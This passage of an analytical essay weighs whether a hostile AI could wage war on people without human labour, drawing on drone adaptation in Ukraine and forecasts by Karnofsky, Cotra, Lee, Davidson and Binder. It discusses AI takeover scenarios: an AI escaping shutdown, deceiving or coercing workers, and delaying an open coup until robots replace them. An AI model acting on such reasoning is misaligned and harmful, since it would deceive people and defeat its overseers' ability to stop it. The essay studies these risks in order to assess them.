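| Both sides' digital work 100 times as fast | 4.02 | 4.02 | 50% |
| Both sides' physical work also halved | 2.02 | 2.02 | 50% |
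| Both sides' digital work 100 times as fast, but AI's physical work takes twice as long | 8.02 | 4.02 | 33% |

If the defenders gain the same speed, the AI's advantage disappears and both sides change their equipment more often. The last row quantifies the argument from human labour. An AI that had lost its workers might still have excellent engineers, but slow physical work would leave it behind for two-thirds of the war.

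Real armies develop several measures at once rather than taking turns, and an AI with millions of copies could prepare answers to countermeasures that nobody had fielded yet. That would remove digital work from the cycle, a case the formula already covers when *s* grows without limit. The four weeks of physical work would remain, though an AI with enough drones, test ranges and labour could run many physical trials at the same time.

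Faster cycles also require more technicians. If each cycle means refitting 10,000 drones at half an hour each, and technicians work 300 hours a month, a six-week cycle needs about 12 technicians and a 2.02-week cycle needs about 36. AI that speeds up design therefore increases the demand for technicians, the labour an AI adversary is most likely to lack.

### The defenders' AI and the off switch

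Much of the disagreement is about whether the defenders would gain the same speed. Companies and governments would have AI systems too, and these might balance a hostile one. Karnofsky thinks they would not if AI systems generally had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them, because the defenders' fast AI engineers would then be working for the other side.

In the table, that would move the defenders from the rows with equal speeds back to those where only the AI is fast, or leave them even worse off, because bad advice can do more harm than none. If their AI were reliable, they would match the hostile AI's digital speed and have most of the world's factories, ports and repair shops. So the reliability of the defenders' own AI may matter more than the hostile AI's engineering skill.

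People also control much of what an AI runs on. They can cut the power to a data centre, disconnect a network or stop deliveries of parts. Karnofsky accepts that the ability to unplug servers would hinder a hostile AI, but he suggests that a large population of AI systems might find somewhere safe from shutdown. He calls this account "necessarily speculative".

The Starlink cut-off supports both sides of this dispute. Russia suddenly lost a service it didn't own, but it soon began distributing substitutes, and some Ukrainian units lost their connections too. Cutting off an AI that ran in ordinary data centres and on public networks could harm the defenders far more, because their hospitals, banks and workshops would use the same electricity and networks.

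### Data, judgment and a real enemy

In an older argument for human labour, from economics, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment needed alongside it. A Georgia Tech article on their work divides a decision into data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgment about how to act in line with one's goals, and the action. In their short article for The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they explain that an AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether getting wet is bad enough to justify carrying an umbrella.

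War often lacks good data and clear judgment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022). Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies relying on AI will need people more than before.

The part of this argument about judgment doesn't apply well to an AI adversary. Goldfarb and Lindsay are describing an army that uses AI as a tool and has to tell it what matters. A system with its own goals would already have a view on what matters, even if that view was bad for everyone else. They were also writing about the commercial machine learning of the time, before language models could write control software for a drone.

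The need for new data is much harder for a hostile AI to escape. Its copies could study every recording of the war in Ukraine, but its enemy would soon do things that weren't in the recordings. The striped trucks are a mild example, because more computing would not have produced the missing photographs. An AI could invent disguises and train on those, but it would have to see the real ones to know which the enemy had chosen.

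A simulation has the same weakness, because a drone trained against one simulated jammer may learn only how that jammer behaves. To find out what a new enemy does, somebody or something has to fly drones, lose some and work out why. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, also puts adaptation ahead of computing speed. Its foreword says that advantage will come from human-machine systems that "adapt more effectively than the adversary". However, the monograph is about how an army should use AI, and even if an army works best with people in it, that doesn't prove an AI couldn't manage without them.

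Some of the missing data is in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

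Her first reply seems stronger for chip factories than for drone workshops. A chip company can record the same process millions of times, but a workshop like the Korsar battalion's deals with new drone models and new jamming every few months. Her second reply would also apply to the workshop if AI learned fast enough, but trial and error happens in the slow, physical part of the cycle.

### Willing workers

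The argument from human labour is weakest where people would willingly keep working. A technician could help with an AI takeover without favouring one. He may think he is serving his country or a company that pays well, and that may in fact be who employs him.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes an AI that directs human workers before it turns on people. In the version where the United States keeps racing China, people have probably lost their last chance to control the AI by the end of 2027. The leading AI still avoids an open coup because people could probably shut it down. In 2028 both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and directs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers come for the salaries. By the end of that year the zones are producing a million robots a month, but the AI doesn't turn on people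 until mid-2030.

The AI in the story therefore has both control and human labour for about two and a half years. It loses the workers when it goes to war, but by then robots have taken over their work. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that events will happen in this order, and its dates are very early. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario, has robots doing only several basic physical service jobs between 2030 and 2032. The first story still shows a gap in the argument, because needing human labour gives an AI a reason to delay fighting people, but not necessarily to give up on it.

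Willing workers could also become much more productive. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a stage in which AI directs human manual workers, using sensors on each worker to give advice in real time. They estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output again, and that people leaving desk jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level.

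The estimate assumes that AI could bring average workers and firms close to the best ones, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are not very confident in it. But a smaller gain would still matter to a drone workshop. The Russian technicians who taught themselves by watching and reading could have an AI talk them through the work as an expert would. If that halved the time for physical work, an AI with willing workers would reach the 2.02-week cycle without robots.

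Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, with robots doing nearly everything else. Lee guesses tens of millions, because even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the other 1 per cent.

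Keeping drones up to date takes far fewer people than making them. By the earlier estimate, 170 to 1,000 technicians could check and refit all the FPV drones that Ukraine expected to build in 2025. A few thousand loyal people could therefore keep a hostile AI's existing fleet up to date until the AI ran short of motors, chips and glass fibre. To get more, it would depend on workers who did not know about its war, much as both armies in Ukraine depend on Chinese fibre factories that sell to anyone.

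In this situation, the argument depends on the claim that an AI making war on people would lose their labour. If enough people keep working, the argument fails, even if AI never becomes able to do manual work such as soldering.

### Coerced or deceived workers

Karnofsky also expects a hostile AI to recruit human helpers through threats and deception. These helpers would do the work for a time, but probably less well, and they might stop.

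Coercion is a poor way to get adaptive work done, because so much of that work begins with somebody volunteering information. A frightened technician can do exactly what he is told and keep quiet about a transmitter that overheats. The sensors that Davidson and Hadshar describe would reveal slow work but would be less likely to reveal a fault he had noticed and not mentioned, although an AI that understood the equipment well might find it anyway.

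Deceived workers have no reason to hold back until they find out. How long that takes depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of discovering the truth and telling the world. The chance that nobody does so is:

chance of secrecy = 0.999^(workers × weeks)

Ten workers would have a 59 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, but 100 workers would have a chance of only about half of 1 per cent. The model assumes that each person finds out independently and that the public believes the first one to speak. In practice, the public might dismiss that person, or colleagues might prefer not to know. Still, a deception involving the millions of people in a supply chain would be hard to keep up unless each person's work looked like an ordinary job.

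Cotra gives a similar reason for wanting to know how many people AI needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more plausible.

The AI would probably lose some of this labour in a war, and the effect would depend on how fast the workers left compared with how fast its drone force became less effective without them. If deceived technicians walked out after a month, an AI with fibre-optic drones might be little affected for a while, whereas one that relied on new radio frequencies would be struggling by the end of the season. The defenders could make the workers leave sooner by telling them whom they were working for, and make the drones outdated sooner by changing their own equipment.

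### Robots only

An AI that relied on no people would lose nothing if people stopped working. But it could keep its force effective only if AI can do the adaptive work without people, including the building, fitting and repair.

That is true today, but writers disagree sharply about how long it will remain so. In a debate with Lee, Cotra says it is more likely than not that within ten years AI could keep itself going and growing without human help. Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance of that within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

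Cotra and Lee differ mainly about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because their software is poor, and that better AI would fix this. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate. A human hand has fine touch and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. He also remembers a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hasn't, though there is no obvious technical obstacle.

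Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra. He thinks robots mostly lack competent control, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He adds that factory work needs nimble fingers because engineers designed it for people who have them. The same goes for drones. It would be hard for a robot to desolder a video transmitter from a cramped frame, but with the standard connectors suggested for Ukrainian drones, it would only have to unplug one part and plug in another.

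Even capable robots would take years to build in quantity. Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. They estimate that robot factories run by AI could at first double the stock in about a year, although one passage in their appendix says a few years. One of their methods starts from US manufacturing, which uses about $2 of buildings and machines for every $1 of value it adds in a year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which they expect better management by AI to shorten. Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

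Suppose an AI had 10,000 useful robots and needed ten million. That is about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the whole build-up a little over five years. Binder also expects a slow start. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time.

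Binder responds to Lee's point about the last 1 per cent. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do that one. This works in a peaceful economy, but an AI at war with people would have nobody to free, so a single task that its robots couldn't do might stop production. It would need every skill in the production chain, or large enough stocks to fight without the missing skills.

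An AI adversary would still depend on people for mines, power lines and repairs during the years it was building up, so it would need willing, coerced or deceived workers before it could rely on robots alone. Until then, people could refuse to work for it if they knew what they were building. Binder describes a similar loss of leverage within ordinary states. Governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and he warns that full automation would end that need.
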